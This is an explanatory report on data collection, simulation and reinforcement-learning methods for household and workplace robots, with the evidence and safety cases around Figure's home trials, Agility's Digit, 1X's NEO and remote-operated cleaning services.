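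The recommended offline evaluation includes simulation, question-and-answer tests of whether a model recognises a hazard, and a limited number of trials on real hardware, analysed statistically. In a laboratory, a firm can replace hot tea with lukewarm water and a toddler with a doll. Sinha and colleagues want developers to combine many cheap, imperfect tests with a few hardware trials, automate the search for dangerous scenarios, grade failures by severity, and continue the evaluation after the first approval.

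This argument is convincing for tests designed to find harm. It is a weaker reason to keep robots away from the public altogether, since Waymo tested for years on public roads with operators ready to take over. Offline testing is also limited because, as Sinha and colleagues acknowledge, world models are poor at predicting events unlike those in their training data, and such events will include some of the worst household accidents.

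### Where the data come from

ABC-130K, the largest openly available collection of recordings of robots performing tasks, contains only 3,500 hours, according to Understanding AI. Language models could learn from text already on the internet, but nobody had been recording how to fold towels in a form that robots could use. Companies are now working hard to get such recordings. In May 2026, the startup Shift offered to clean any New York City apartment for free. Its cleaners wore caps with cameras under the brims, and Shift planned to sell the footage to robotics companies.

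| Source | What it records | What it misses | Who bears the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video of people working | Many homes, objects and ways of doing a chore | Force, touch, and the joint movements a robot would need | Nobody is near a robot, but residents give up some privacy |
| Gloves, exoskeletons and hand-held grippers | Hand movements closer to a robot's, in some devices with touch | The robot's weight, reach and balance | The wearer, from ordinary household accidents |
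| Teleoperated robots in laboratories or hired homes | The robot's own camera images, joint positions and commands | Often the forces that a person's hands would feel | Operators and staff near the machine |
| Simulation | Every movement, contact and failure that the simulator can model | Materials and contacts that it models badly | Nobody |

Video is the easiest way to cover a wide range of homes, and for some skills it may be enough. *Project Go-Big*, from the humanoid maker Figure, describes collecting footage in homes through a partnership with the property company Brookfield. Figure's robot learned to navigate from human video alone. Video of someone crossing a room shows their direction and speed, which is most of what a robot needs to do the same. Video may not be enough for a task like washing a wine glass, because it doesn't show how hard the person is gripping the glass.

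Wearable and hand-held devices make the person move more like a robot, so the recordings need less translation. *RDT2*, a 2026 project, used a hand-held device to collect over 10,000 hours of household demonstrations, nearly three times the size of ABC-130K. People can use such a device in an ordinary kitchen without bringing in a heavy machine.

Teleoperation records the inputs the finished controller will receive and the commands it will have to produce. A reporter for Understanding AI watched men in China wearing virtual-reality headsets steer humanoids as the robots opened fridges, swept up rubbish and moved pillows. The work is slow. Operators make mistakes and have to put the objects back, so an hour of an operator's time yields about 20 minutes of usable recording for short tasks, according to one estimate in a simulation study from the Allen Institute for AI.

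Paying people by volume can lower the quality of any of these human demonstrations, because collectors may then care more about the number of recordings, as Sinha and colleagues warn. Even good demonstrations don't show the learned controller's own mistakes. A developer has to run the controller to see those mistakes before deployment, either in simulation or on a real robot around the developer's own staff.

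### Training by trial and error

Figure teaches a robot to walk by training it in simulation, as Understanding AI describes. Engineers build a digital copy of the robot inside a physics simulator. At first the virtual robot moves more or less at random and falls over. A program scores each attempt, for example by adding points for forward movement and subtracting them for a fall. The training algorithm then makes the controller more likely to repeat movements that led to high scores, and the robot tries again, millions of times. This method is called reinforcement learning, and the score is called the reward.

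A controller trained in one simulated world may come to depend on details of that world, such as the exact grip of the floor. Engineers therefore randomise the conditions, for example by training a walking robot on thousands of different terrains. Training looks for the controller with the highest average total reward over many attempts under these varied conditions, written E[Σ rₜ], where rₜ is the reward at time t. Engineers can penalise harm by subtracting reward whenever the simulated arm hits a simulated person, which they can't do when the controller only imitates an operator. But a rare hazard barely changes the average unless engineers stage it more often or attach a very large penalty.

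Simulation has produced impressive results for walking. Figure gave a controller the equivalent of years of practice in a few hours, and it then worked on the physical robot. Skild trained a controller for a four-legged robot for the equivalent of 1,000 years, and it still worked after engineers sawed the robot's legs in half. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes a whole-body controller that handles balance as well as walking, trained in more than 200,000 parallel simulated environments and on over 1,000 hours of recorded human movement. According to Understanding AI, practically every company making humanoids now uses simulation to teach them to walk.

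Handling objects is much harder to learn this way. A robot that moves at random could make millions of attempts without ever picking up a hammer and hitting a nail, so it would never earn a reward to learn from. In 2017, researchers found that a simulated robot failed to learn the task when they rewarded only the finished job. Engineers can also reward intermediate steps, such as touching the hammer and then lifting it, but they have to design new rewards for each task. With such rewards, the robot learned in 50 hours, though its technique was awkward. When the researchers also supplied 25 human demonstrations, it learned in about six hours and handled the hammer better.

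The awkward grip came partly from the simulator's imperfect model of friction, which let the robot succeed with a hold that would probably fail on a real hammer. This simulation gap affects safety as well as performance, because a robot that swings a hammer with too weak a grip may throw it across the room. The gap is likely to be larger for kitchen work than for walking, because walking mostly involves the ground and the robot's own body, which its makers can measure, while a kitchen contains hundreds of objects they have never weighed or touched.

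### The Allen Institute study

Ranjay Krishna, who co-supervised the Allen Institute's project, told Understanding AI that his team had bet on a large and varied enough set of simulations to overcome the simulation gap. *MolmoB0T* (2026) explains that the controller learned from camera images to imitate a scripted planner, rather than by trial and error. The planner performed each task knowing the exact position of every simulated object. If it dropped something, it tried again, so the recordings include recoveries. The team discarded the attempts that failed altogether.

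The researchers produced 1.7 million recordings, or 5,704 hours, across about 94,200 simulated environments. They varied the lighting, surfaces, friction, weights and camera positions. DROID, a widely used set of real recordings, has 350 hours from 564 places. Each simulated hour cost $2 to $5 in computing, so the whole dataset would cost under $30,000 even at the higher price.

The team then tested the controller on a real robot arm, without training it on any real robot data. In 120 trials in a kitchen, a workroom, a bedroom and an office, it had to put a named object, such as an apple or a mug, into the right container. It succeeded 79.2% of the time, compared with 39.2% for π0.5, whose developers had used more than 10,000 hours of real recordings.

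Simulated data explain only part of that lead. When the researchers trained the older π0 design on their simulated data, it reached 46.5%, so most of the remaining improvement came from a better model and training method. Still, this version did much better than the original π0, which has the same design but was trained on real recordings. Simulation can therefore replace a great deal of teleoperation for picking up rigid objects from a table.

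The evidence for harder tasks is thin. In nine attempts at pulling open real doors, the robot grasped the handle four times and opened the door twice, although hardware faults interfered. A controller of the same kind had opened 77.7% of the doors in simulation. The results also only partly support Krishna's bet on variety. More demonstrations made the controller better at picking things up, but spreading the same number of them over more simulated houses made little difference. The researchers suspect that variety in shapes matters more than variety in rooms.

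*MolmoB0T* acknowledges that its method covers rigid and hinged objects, because simulators handle them well, but leaves out cloth, rope, food, liquids and tasks that need close contact, such as fitting a peg into a hole. A kitchen robot would routinely encounter most of these. The researchers also say that reliable deployment may need data from the place where the robot will work, including records of the controller's failures and of human interventions.

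A developer can make the simulation match that place more closely. *RFW-A* (2026) describes a library of 400,000 simulated objects with moving parts, in over 500 categories. For each real door or drawer, the researchers picked the most similar simulated one and could adjust its dimensions to fit. They trained controllers entirely in simulation and tested them on five real tasks, ten times each. Adapting and varying the objects improved the results without extra demonstrations. However, ten trials per task is a small test. To use the method in a customer's kitchen, a firm would also first have to find out what the cupboards are like.

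### Figure's trials in thirty homes

In September 2026 Figure tried to skip that preparation. Its chief executive, Brett Adcock (2026), announced that the company had rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and put its robot to work in them without new training. Using the Helix 2.5 controller, the robot attempted each of three chores 140 times. GeekPark, a Chinese technology publication, reports the results in *Figure AI Claims to Have Found a Scaling Law for Robots* (2026).

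| Chore | What counted as success | Successes in 140 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Making a bed | Pillows in place, duvet the right way round and covering the bed | 94 (67%) |
| Folding towels | All four towels folded and in the basket | 87 (62%) |
| Tidying toys | All 13 to 15 toys in the basket | 56 (40%) |

In total, the robot succeeded in 237 of 420 trials, or 56%. Figure gave no credit for partly finished jobs, so the robot was better at individual steps than this rate suggests. If each towel had the same independent chance of success, a 62% success rate for four towels would mean about 89% for each one. The same calculation gives about 94% for each toy the robot had to put away.

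Tencent Technology's *Figure Rented 30 Homes* reports that Figure had trained the robot on all three chores with recordings from other places, but not in these homes or with these toys, towels and bedding. A person and an AI model checked that the test objects did not appear in the recordings of the chores. Figure used one version of the controller for each chore and did not adjust it between homes. According to ifanr's *Figure Sends a Robot into Strangers' Homes Empty-Handed for the First Time* (2026), the evaluation was blind.

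Figure trained Helix 2.5 on Index, its large collection of recordings of human behaviour, before training it on the chores. It also tested a second controller that skipped Index but was otherwise the same, and that controller succeeded in about 9% of trials. This is good evidence that recordings of people can help a robot in unfamiliar homes. But both networks started from random settings, so the second had learned nothing before the chores. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether Index is a better starting point than the web images and text that most developers use, and that Figure used for the previous version, Helix 02.

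The comparison with Helix 02 is perhaps more encouraging for the test-first route. Helix 02 needed recordings from the site where it would work. ifanr reports that Helix 2.5 matched Helix 02's single-site success rate in 30 homes it had never entered, with half as much data on the chores.

The trials provide much less evidence about safety. Figure counted a trial as failed if a person had to step in to prevent harm or if the robot ran out of time, so the 183 failures could include both a robot that was slow with the last towel and one that was about to pull over a lamp. *MolmoB0T* has the same limitation, since a high-speed collision and an apple left beside the bowl both count as failed trials. A safety case would need to separate these events and grade them by severity. It would also need to cover successful trials, because a robot can knock something while making a bed and still finish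 if nobody thinks the contact is serious enough to stop it.

The chores and the people present also posed fairly little risk. Toys, towels and bedding are soft or light, and none of the three jobs involves heat, blades or chemicals. Zhidongxi's *Figure's New Model Is Here* (2026) describes a video in which staff scatter objects around a room and someone hands the robot a basket. So people came within its reach, but they knew what it was about to do. The 420 trials are also far too few to reveal a failure that happens once in 100,000.

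Even so, the trials are useful for a safety case because they show that a firm can measure how its controller behaves in real, unfamiliar homes before any customer lives with the robot. From the results, the firm can also expect nearly half of the robot's attempts at these chores to end unfinished, so its safety case has to explain what the robot does when it stops partway, perhaps while holding a duvet and standing in a doorway.

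### Whether the data gap can close without customers

The main objection to waiting is that developers may never collect enough data before deployment. Most of the experts Understanding AI interviewed did not share Krishna's and Pathak's optimism about simulation. If simulators cannot handle the soft and wet parts of housework, developers will need real recordings of them, and by one estimate robotics is 100,000 years of data short. Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* (2025) calls generalisation the biggest challenge in robotics, because every home has different objects in different places. A thousand robots in a thousand homes would encounter that variety every day, and they would record the failures and interventions that the Allen Institute's researchers think reliable deployment may require.

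A test-first developer can reply that cameras reach homes more easily than robots do. Figure says Index gains about 35 minutes of human experience every second, according to Tencent Technology. That is roughly 50,000 hours a day, so Index gains more than the 3,500 hours in ABC-130K in under two hours. Reaching 100,000 years would still take nearly half a century at that rate, but nobody knows whether robots need that much. Figure has some evidence that more data helps. It trained controllers on one, two, four and eight portions of Index, and GeekPark reports that each doubling reduced the error in predicting the robot's next movement. The fourth result was almost exactly what the first three predicted.

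This finding is about prediction error, which is not the same as success at a chore. Figure has measured success only by comparing a controller with Index to one without it. A lower average error also does not show that the controller has improved in the rare moments when a child is in the way.

A company can't learn from video how its own controller fails, but it can learn this by testing the robot in rented homes. Figure's robot failed 183 times in the Bay Area, and the company could study those failures without exposing any family to them. Testing in thousands of rented homes would be expensive, whereas customers would pay to have the robot. That gives a firm a reason to prefer customers, but it doesn't show that the firm needs them to get the data.

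Two of Figure's critics doubt that the robot is close to ready, for different reasons. Tony Zhao, whose company Sunday Robotics also makes a home robot, wrote that useful work takes reliability as well as generalisation. Sunday reports that its controller folded 778 of 785 garments, though GeekPark cautions that folding one garment is an easier test than folding four towels in a row. Nikolai Ensslen, who is also developing humanoid systems, argued that the 56% proves that imitation learning does not generalise. That goes too far, since the robot finished 237 chores in homes it had never entered. If he is right that imitation has a low ceiling, more recordings of people folding towels won't help much, wherever a firm makes them. Early deployment would then be worth its risks only if the firm could learn from its robots' mistakes as well as from more demonstrations.

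Data collected in rented homes doesn't include residents' behavior. A toddler may grab the other end of a towel the robot is holding, or a dog may run off with it, and the firm's employees are unlikely to reproduce this behavior. The firm can act out such scenes with dolls or simulate them, but only if it anticipates them. It could also pay families to spend an afternoon with the robot while staff stand by, but it would then have begun deployment, because people outside the firm would be next to the machine.

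## The case for starting in restricted workplaces

A firm can also start in a workplace that keeps people away from the robot or trains them to work near it, and learn from a working robot without sending it into family homes. The kitchen firm might put its first robots in the dishwashing room of a large hotel. The hotel might pay for a machine that only stacks plates, while a household would probably expect more for its money. The hotel can keep guests and children out of the room and show its staff how to stop the robot. A dropped plate does little damage and gives the firm a recording of a real failure.

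The restrictions also simplify the safety argument. An engineer can use a switch on the gate to verify the firm's claim that nobody is inside the barrier while the robot moves. A claim that the robot will never hit a child is harder to verify, because it depends on how a trained model behaves in situations the firm may not have thought of. If the barrier can contain the robot and anything it throws, the firm doesn't need to predict every mistake the controller could make.

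### Goldberg's 100,000-year gap

Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at UC Berkeley, has another reason for starting with narrow jobs. He doubts general-purpose robots will get enough data any other way. His 2025 *Science Robotics* editorial, *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap"*, bases the figure in its title on the text and images used to train large AI models, which would take a person about 100,000 years to read or view. Goldberg credits that estimate to a 2024 post by Kevin Black of Physical Intelligence. As a rough check, someone reading 250 words a minute without sleeping would get through 13 trillion words in that time.

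Training a robot requires video paired with the commands that moved the robot. The largest such dataset that Goldberg knew of held about one year of recordings, which many people and robots collected together in under a year. At that rate, collecting as much data as ChatGPT was trained on would take 100,000 years.

This calculation assumes that an hour of robot data is equal to an hour of reading, that robots need as many hours as language models did, and that collection never speeds up. Goldberg suspects that robots need even more hours, because physical work is more complex. He also sees little hope of teleoperation catching up, since eight hours of work yields only eight hours of data (*Why humanoid robots aren't advancing as fast as AI chatbots*, The Robot Report, 2025).

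He doesn't expect simulation or internet video to fill the gap soon either. Simulators make errors of less than a millimetre, and an error that small can make a robot drop a glass of water instead of carrying it. YouTube has about 35,000 years of video, but exact finger movements are hard for software to recover from a flat image.

Goldberg proposes using conventional engineering to get robots into commercial use. Engineers write explicit models of geometry and physics, for example to plan an arm's path round a shelf, and combine them with learned components. They can test, repair and replace each part separately, which would also help with a safety case. Once the robot does one job well enough to sell, the firm uses the data it collects on the job to improve it and train it for a related job.

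Ambi Robotics, which Goldberg co-founded, sells parcel-sorting machines that work this way. They drop a parcel a few times an hour, and human operators help. Over four years, the machines sorted more than 100 million parcels and together recorded 22 years of data. Ambi has since expanded into stacking parcels.

Ambi is good evidence that conventional engineering can get a robot into paid work, but it collects data far too slowly to close the gap. At 5.5 years of data per year, collecting 100,000 years of data would take about 18,000 years. A company with 10,000 robots recording day and night could collect that much in a decade, if their work was varied enough. Goldberg's plan therefore depends on very large fleets, or on robots needing much less data than his estimate implies.

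His other example is Waymo, which also began with one job. But Waymo's cars do that job among pedestrians, so the example supports starting with a narrow task more than it supports putting the robot behind a fence.

### Replies to the estimate

The blog post *How can we get enough data to train a robot GPT?* starts with a similar number and reduces it to less than a year. It assumes that a robot needs 2 trillion useful pieces of data and records ten per second, which would take one robot about 6,300 years of working continuously. Allowing for idle time and repetition raises this to 70,000 years, or 70 years for a fleet of 1,000 robots. The post then adds ten years of simulation and ten years of human video for every robot-year, and divides by ten twice to get 0.7 years.

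The last step is too generous because one year of robot data, ten of simulation and ten of video add up to 21 years of data, not 100, unless the sources multiply each other's value. Dividing by 21 gives a little over three years. That is still a feasible project, and the post estimates its cost at about a billion dollars. The post acknowledges that the calculation fails if the hard part is contact between the gripper and the object, because then only more robot data would help.

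Collection has also sped up. Scale AI, a data company, reported gathering more than 100,000 hours of real-world robotics data in one year, according to IBM's *The data gap that's holding back robotics*. That is over 11 years of recordings, compared with one year in Goldberg's estimate. *The Data Pyramid in Robotics*, by the investment firm Wing, describes how the startup Rhoda AI first trains a model on hundreds of millions of internet videos, then adapts it to a particular robot with as little as 10 to 20 hours of that robot's data. Figure's trials in 30 rented homes also suggest that recordings of people are more useful than Goldberg expected, though the success rate was 56%, which other data could still improve considerably.

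Larger models may make better use of existing data. Amato, Hutchinson and colleagues debate this in *Data will solve robotics and automation* (Science Robotics, 2025). In MIT CSAIL's *MIT roboticists debate the future of robotics*, Russ Tedrake described a two-armed robot that learned to core and slice apples of different sizes and firmness. As his team added demonstrations across several tasks, the robot began to recover from mistakes in ways that engineers used to program by hand. Leslie Kaelbling replied that without mathematical models, developers risk building systems that work "until they suddenly don't". Her point matters more for a safety case, which has to deal with rare failures.

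Neither side has much reason to reject field data. Goldberg accepts that purely learned systems will eventually win. Karol Hausman and Tobi Springenberg of Physical Intelligence, who believe in scaling up general models, also consider real-world robot experience essential, according to Sequoia Capital's *Training General Robots for Any Task*. They disagree with Goldberg mainly about whether a robot needs conventional engineering to become useful enough to deploy.

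### Agility's Digit

Several humanoid makers have started in factories and warehouses. Figure deployed a robot at a BMW plant in South Carolina, and Agility Robotics put its humanoid, Digit, to work at Amazon in 2023. Digit has mostly moved plastic bins and baskets. At a car-parts factory owned by Schaeffler, it carries 25-pound baskets from a stamping press to a conveyor belt, and each trip takes about a minute. By September 2026, Digit was working at nine customer sites and had logged more than 65,000 hours, according to Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026).

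All of Agility Robotics' deployed robots have worked behind barriers when their movement or balance could endanger someone. The company's *Built for the Real World* describes how Agility improved its other safeguards but still could not remove the barriers. The third version of its Digit robot had only a remote emergency stop. Agility then added an external safety controller, but this created a new hazard because the robot fell over if it lost contact with the controller. Later, the company added a separate onboard safety computer to intervene when the main software made a bad decision, a controlled stop that finishes before the power cuts out, and a control pendant for workers at the site. Agility still judged these measures insufficient to protect people standing nearby.

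Removing the barriers requires what the company calls cooperative safety, which means that people and the robot can share a space without handling the same object. Melonee Wise, Agility's chief product officer at the time, listed seven problems to solve first in an article by Tech Briefs (2025):

- detecting people
- interaction between people and the robot
- safety zones around the robot
- the robot's response when someone enters a zone
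- faults in the safety system
- control of the load
- safe hands or grippers

Self-driving warehouse carts already stop when someone gets too close. Wise explained why that isn't enough for a humanoid, which has to balance and touch things to do its job. It has to approach a basket while keeping away from the person beside it, so its detector must tell the two apart. McKinsey's *Meet your robotic coworker*, an interview with Agility, adds that the robot must then power off some of its parts to become harmless. A two-legged robot must also do this without falling.

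Agility announced Digit 5 in September 2026 as its first humanoid able to work without barriers, and plans to ship it in 2027. The robot will use new sensors and AI to detect people, then stop or sit down to avoid a collision. Lights and sounds will warn people before it moves. Its planned work includes loading machines, sorting parts and inspecting items. *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One* (Koetsier, 2026) reports that Agility is also working with FORT Robotics on a pendant for stopping a robot instantly and on sensing beyond the robot's own sensors.

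Agility also has a commercial reason to remove the barriers. Its chief business officer, Daniel Diez, told Bloomberg, in a report reprinted by Claims Journal, that a warehouse can't use 150 robots if each one needs its own plexiglass enclosure. Agility earned about $1.8 million in revenue in 2025 and had an operating loss of $140 million. It has about $300 million in multiyear orders, but investors have funded most of Digit's development so far. Early revenue is therefore a weaker argument for starting in restricted workplaces than it first appears, at least for a company developing its own humanoid.

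### How a controller learns from its work

A robot's work improves it only if somebody turns the recordings into training data. *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Physical Intelligence, describes in detail one way to do this, called RECAP, which uses demonstrations, human corrections and the robot's own attempts.

A controller that only imitates can at best match its demonstrations, and its small errors add up. A crooked first fold may leave a shirt in a position that no operator recorded. With RECAP, engineers first train the controller on demonstrations of the task. The robot then tries the task, sometimes alone and sometimes with an operator who takes over when it makes a mistake. People label each attempt as a success or a failure.

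A second model learns from these recordings to predict how the rest of an attempt will go. Each step costs one point, and a failed attempt costs many more. The model's prediction at time t, V(oₜ), is the total reward it expects from then on. The advantage of an action measures whether the robot did better than expected over the next n steps:

A = Σr + V(oₜ₊ₙ) − V(oₜ)

Here Σr is the total reward during those n steps. Suppose the model predicts that a shirt needs 100 more steps, and ten steps later it predicts 80. The advantage is −10 − 80 + 100 = 10, because the robot got 20 steps closer in ten steps. If the robot had dropped a sleeve and the prediction had risen to 120, the advantage would be −30.

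RECAP labels actions above a set threshold as positive and the others as negative, then trains the controller on all of them with their labels. When the robot works, engineers give the controller the positive label, so it produces actions like those labeled positive in training. This lets it learn from bad attempts without copying them. Operators' corrections always count as positive. These corrections mainly fix large mistakes, while the robot's own attempts improve its speed and the finer details, because even expert operators are inconsistent and interrupting the robot is disruptive.

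| Task | Practice in each of two rounds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Folding T-shirts and shorts | 300 attempts without corrections | 50% more items folded per hour |
| Assembling boxes | 600 attempts alone and 360 with corrections | Twice as many boxes per hour |
| Folding one T-shirt with the collar facing up | 600 attempts without corrections | 97% success |

The box-assembling robot completed fewer boxes per hour after the first round, then improved in the second. On espresso and the harder laundry task, adding data from the robot roughly halved the failure rate and more than doubled the number of tasks completed per hour. The robot made espresso for 13 hours straight and folded laundry in an unfamiliar home for more than two hours without interruption. People still had to label the attempts, correct some of them and reset the scene.

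The scoring also creates a safety problem. The robot loses a point for each step, so it learns to hurry. If it swings its arm quickly past a worker's face and still folds the shirt, RECAP may label the swing as positive. A firm would have to count near misses as failures, and a person or a system would have to detect them.

Physical Intelligence and two partners, Weave and Ultra, have reported results from customers' sites. Weave's robots fold clothes at businesses, including a San Francisco laundromat. Physical Intelligence (2026) found that adding Weave's data to the controller's initial training cut repeated missed grasps by 42% and human interventions by 50%. Ultra's robots pack online orders in warehouses, and adding their data raised the number of items packed per hour. One Ultra robot worked a full shift at 96.4% autonomy, with remote staff helping when it got stuck.

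Other researchers are trying to make this learning continuous. *Learning While Deploying* (2026) describes a system that improves a general controller with experience from a fleet, and *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) studies learning in fleets of up to 96 robots without additional expert demonstrations. This could quickly spread both useful and harmful behavior from one warehouse to every other robot. Each update also produces a different controller, so hours of safe operation by the old version are only indirect evidence about the new one. RECAP retrains in batches, which gives a firm time to test each version before release. A firm that updates its robots continuously would have to limit what an update can change or test each update automatically.

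### What carries over to homes

A thousand hours of one-minute trips gives Digit 60,000 recordings of nearly the same job. They may include useful failures, such as a jammed conveyor or a badly placed basket, but they won't teach a robot to wash a wine glass. *How can we get enough data to train a robot GPT?* is optimistic about the data gap but doubtful about industrial data, because most deployed robots repeat one task in one place. Goldberg also says that general-purpose robots need variety, which repetitive jobs such as welding rarely provide. Parcel sorting is better because the objects vary, but an error rate that a warehouse tolerates could be unacceptable in a kitchen.

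Transfer should be better when the workplace task is also a household task. Weave chose laundry partly for this reason, and a shirt in a laundromat is much like a shirt at home. Physical Intelligence's figures don't separate the two settings, so they don't show how much laundromat data helps in a house. General models may reduce the need to find a workplace for each household chore. Physical Intelligence's π0.7, released in April 2026, can operate an espresso machine without further training about as well as specialised controllers trained on the task. But the less task-specific training a model needs, the less reason a firm has to start in workplaces to collect data.

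Better models can't supply the missing evidence about people. Axios' *Why robots need fences* compares the cages around humanoids with the limited areas where robotaxis operate, but it omits that Waymo's service areas are full of pedestrians, while a cage is meant to have nobody in it. Waymo could learn how its cars behaved around people in its first small area. Digit's 65,000 hours can show how often it fell, dropped a basket or lost its connection, but hours behind a barrier can't show how often it would have hit a worker standing next to it.

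Even the evidence about falls applies only partly to Digit 5, which has redesigned legs. It is also heavy, at 129 kg according to Zhidongxi's *Agility Releases the Digit 5 Humanoid Robot* (2026). Agility or another firm could collect some of the missing evidence before removing the barriers. It could run the new detection system on fenced robots, record every worker who walks past, and check how many the system missed or noticed too late. Nobody would be in danger, and a busy warehouse would supply thousands of encounters. But most would be with upright adults who know to keep clear of the robot, so a system that detected all of them might still miss a toddler crawling under a table.

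Agility acknowledges that moving from factories to homes is a large step. It plans to move first into places such as hospital storerooms, where trained staff also work, and says that robots among the public will need more advanced technology and more evidence. Cooperative safety wouldn't be enough for many household jobs, because it doesn't cover a person and a robot handling the same object. A home robot may have to hand someone a cup or take a plate from a child, and a warehouse robot that stops whenever a person comes close will never have done either.

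## The case for entering homes early with human operators

A firm can deploy a robot that can't yet clean a kitchen by itself by paying someone in an office to control it remotely. The customer gets a clean kitchen on the first visit. This is a way around Pathak's chicken-and-egg problem, because the operator does the useful work and their commands become training data.

Supporters of early supervised deployment argue that no laboratory can reproduce the variety of people's homes, and even the homes Figure rented had no families in them. Bernt Børnich, chief executive of the home-robot company 1X, makes the commercial argument in Ynetnews' *NEO*: "If we don't have your data, we can't improve the product."

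Supervised work also shows the firm where its controller falls short. Each time an operator takes over, the firm gets a recording of something the controller could not do and can train on the operator's correction, as Physical Intelligence does with RECAP.

### 1X's NEO

*NEO Home Robot* (Jang, Sleeper and Børnich, 2025) announces pre-orders for a humanoid that costs $20,000, or $499 a month. *For $20,000, a humanoid robot will do your household chores for you* (Merritt, 2025) reports that the robot moves slowly and runs for four hours on a charge, and that renters must commit to six months.

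NEO weighs 30 kg, less than a quarter as much as Agility's Digit 5. Its motors move the joints by pulling on tendons, which 1X says makes the movements gentle and lets the robot give way around people. A soft polymer lattice covers its whole body. These features should make a bump fairly harmless. At half a metre per second, an assumed walking pace, NEO has less than 4 joules of kinetic energy.

A fall is more serious. NEO is about 1.7 metres tall, and if its weight is centred halfway up, toppling to the floor releases roughly 250 joules. The padding would absorb some of that, but a toddler underneath could still be hurt. NEO can also lift 68 kg, so its safety depends partly on software that limits how hard it pushes. The launch announcement calls NEO the safest humanoid on earth but gives no measurements of contact force.

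1X promised that its home robot NEO would open doors for guests, fetch things and turn off the lights at night from the first day. BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger* suggests that NEO probably can't do any task longer than 30 seconds alone. For a chore NEO doesn't know, the owner books a "1X Expert", a remote operator who guides the robot through it while the system records the work. 1X has since announced that a world model lets NEO start learning by itself. But Vargas (2026), in *Home robots can already walk*, still considered reliable autonomy missing in July 2026, despite hands that can sense touch and control their force.

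According to Ynetnews, NEO owners can use an app to set the hours when an operator may take control, and 1X will blur the faces of people who don't want to appear on video. No operator can take control without the owner's approval, according to remio's *Inside the 1X NEO Robot*. Owners can also mark rooms as off limits, which The Robot Report describes as places the robot will never go and Ynetnews describes as places it may not enter under remote control. The difference matters to a parent who wants NEO kept out of a nursery at all times.

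The number of NEOs in customers' homes in December 2026 is not established, so NEO can't yet serve as evidence that the supervised route works. heise online's *1X to deliver humanoid household robot Neo to US customers in 2026* reports that 1X planned its first private deliveries by the end of the year. Under 1X's *Pre-Order Terms* (2025), a deposit buys only a place on a waiting list, with no promised date. The Next Web's *OpenAI-backed 1X opens California factory targeting 10,000 home humanoid robots* reports that the factory's first robots would go to 1X's laboratory and internal home tests before any customer deliveries. The website Robots in Life claims that about 20 units had shipped by early 2026, which seems to conflict with that account unless the robots went to testers.

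### Cleaning visits in San Francisco and China

Tau Robotics, a San Francisco startup, began selling home cleaning by humanoid robot in late July 2026 at $30 an hour. Its staff bring the robot to the customer's home and take everything away afterwards. Its chief executive, Alex Koch, told ABC News that current AI can't fully control a humanoid, so a person operates it from a central location with help from AI (*San Francisco company offers cleaning service using humanoid robots*, 2026). This person decides when to let the robot do a task alone and when to take over (Maxam, *San Francisco residents can now book humanoid robots for regular home cleaning*, 2026).

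Tau also limits the work. The Gadgeteer's *Tau’s $30 Robot Cleaner Signs Away Your Home Footage* (2026) lists ladders, heavy furniture, biohazards and anything outdoors as excluded, and PYMNTS's *$30 an Hour Buys a Robot Housekeeper in San Francisco* adds medication and cash. An adult must stay home for the whole visit. These rules begin to define an operating domain, and Tau can enforce them more easily than 1X could because its operator attends every visit and its staff take the robot away.

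The trial has been small. CBS News' *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen* (2026) reports that Tau opened it to 1,000 households and that each robot costs $50,000 to make. But KTVU's *Robot house cleaning service is being offered in this Bay Area city* reports that in August the company had only eight robots, most of them used for development. Even if all eight had cleaned homes for 40 hours a week, they would have needed 11 weeks to match the 3,500 hours in ABC-130K. By December Tau had added Los Angeles and was usually sending two robots to each visit, but the case for this kind of data still has to be based on its quality.

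Gadget Review's *Gatsby’s Robot Housemaid Makes First U.S. House Call* describes a similar service from Gatsby, another San Francisco startup, which uses other companies' robots. In May 2026 Gatsby charged a customer $150 for a visit. Geekspin's *The Jetsons future is here, robots will clean your home for $150* reports that Gatsby picked the customer at random from a waiting list and that the robot worked alone in the apartment for about three hours. Gatsby called the visit fully autonomous. If that is accurate, the robot did more than Tau thinks the technology allows, but one visit provides almost no evidence about rare failures.

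The robotics company X Square and the home-help platform 58.com offer a service in Beijing and Shenzhen in which a human cleaner works alongside an AI-operated robot, according to AFP's *AI robot cleaners leave the lab for China’s living rooms* (2026). An X Square engineer helps the robot into the apartment, and it uses its cameras to find places to clean. The cleaner, Lin, said the robot had reduced her workload "a bit". AFP considers such services largely a way for companies to gather data and a novelty for customers.

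| Service | Price | Who controls the robot | Who is in the home |
|---|---|---|---|
| NEO | $20,000, or $499 a month | The controller for basic tasks; a remote operator for chores the owner books | Possibly nobody |
| Tau | $30 an hour | A remote operator and AI together | An adult, throughout the visit |
| Gatsby | $150 for the May visit | The controller, according to Gatsby | No one needs to work beside the robot |
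| X Square and 58.com | 149 yuan ($22) for three hours | The controller | A professional cleaner |

A professional cleaner can see the whole room, not just what the cameras on the robot's head and wrists show, and can move a child out of the way. She is only a partial safeguard, though, because she has her own work to do and may have her back to the robot when it makes a mistake. She also needs a way to stop the robot.

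### Four kinds of human supervision

Companies and reporters often describe a robot as having a "human in the loop". This can mean that a person directs every movement, or only that someone reviews the video afterward.

| Arrangement | What the operator does | Who can stop the robot | How quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full teleoperation | Directs the movements | The operator, or a person at home with a stop control | After one human reaction, the network delay and the robot's stopping time |
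| Continuous watching | Watches live while the controller directs the movements | The operator, or a person at home with a stop control | The same, plus the time it takes to realise that the controller is making a mistake |
| Help on request | Connects when the robot or owner asks | Until the operator connects, only a person at home or a runtime monitor | For the operator, seconds to hours, depending on how the request works |
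| Review afterwards | Studies the recordings | Only a person at home or a runtime monitor | The reviewer is too late for this event but may prevent the next one |

For the arrangements with a live operator, the distance the robot's hand travels before it stops is roughly

d = v(r + n + s/2)

where v is the hand's speed, r is the time the operator takes to notice and react, n is the network delay in both directions, and s is the time the robot takes to slow evenly to a halt. Suppose the hand moves at 0.5 metres per second, the network adds 0.2 seconds and the robot needs 0.7 seconds to stop. An operator who reacts in one second stops the hand after about 0.8 metres. If the operator was watching passively and needs three seconds, the hand travels almost 1.8 metres. These numbers are invented, but they suggest that a firm would gain more from keeping its operators alert than from a faster connection.

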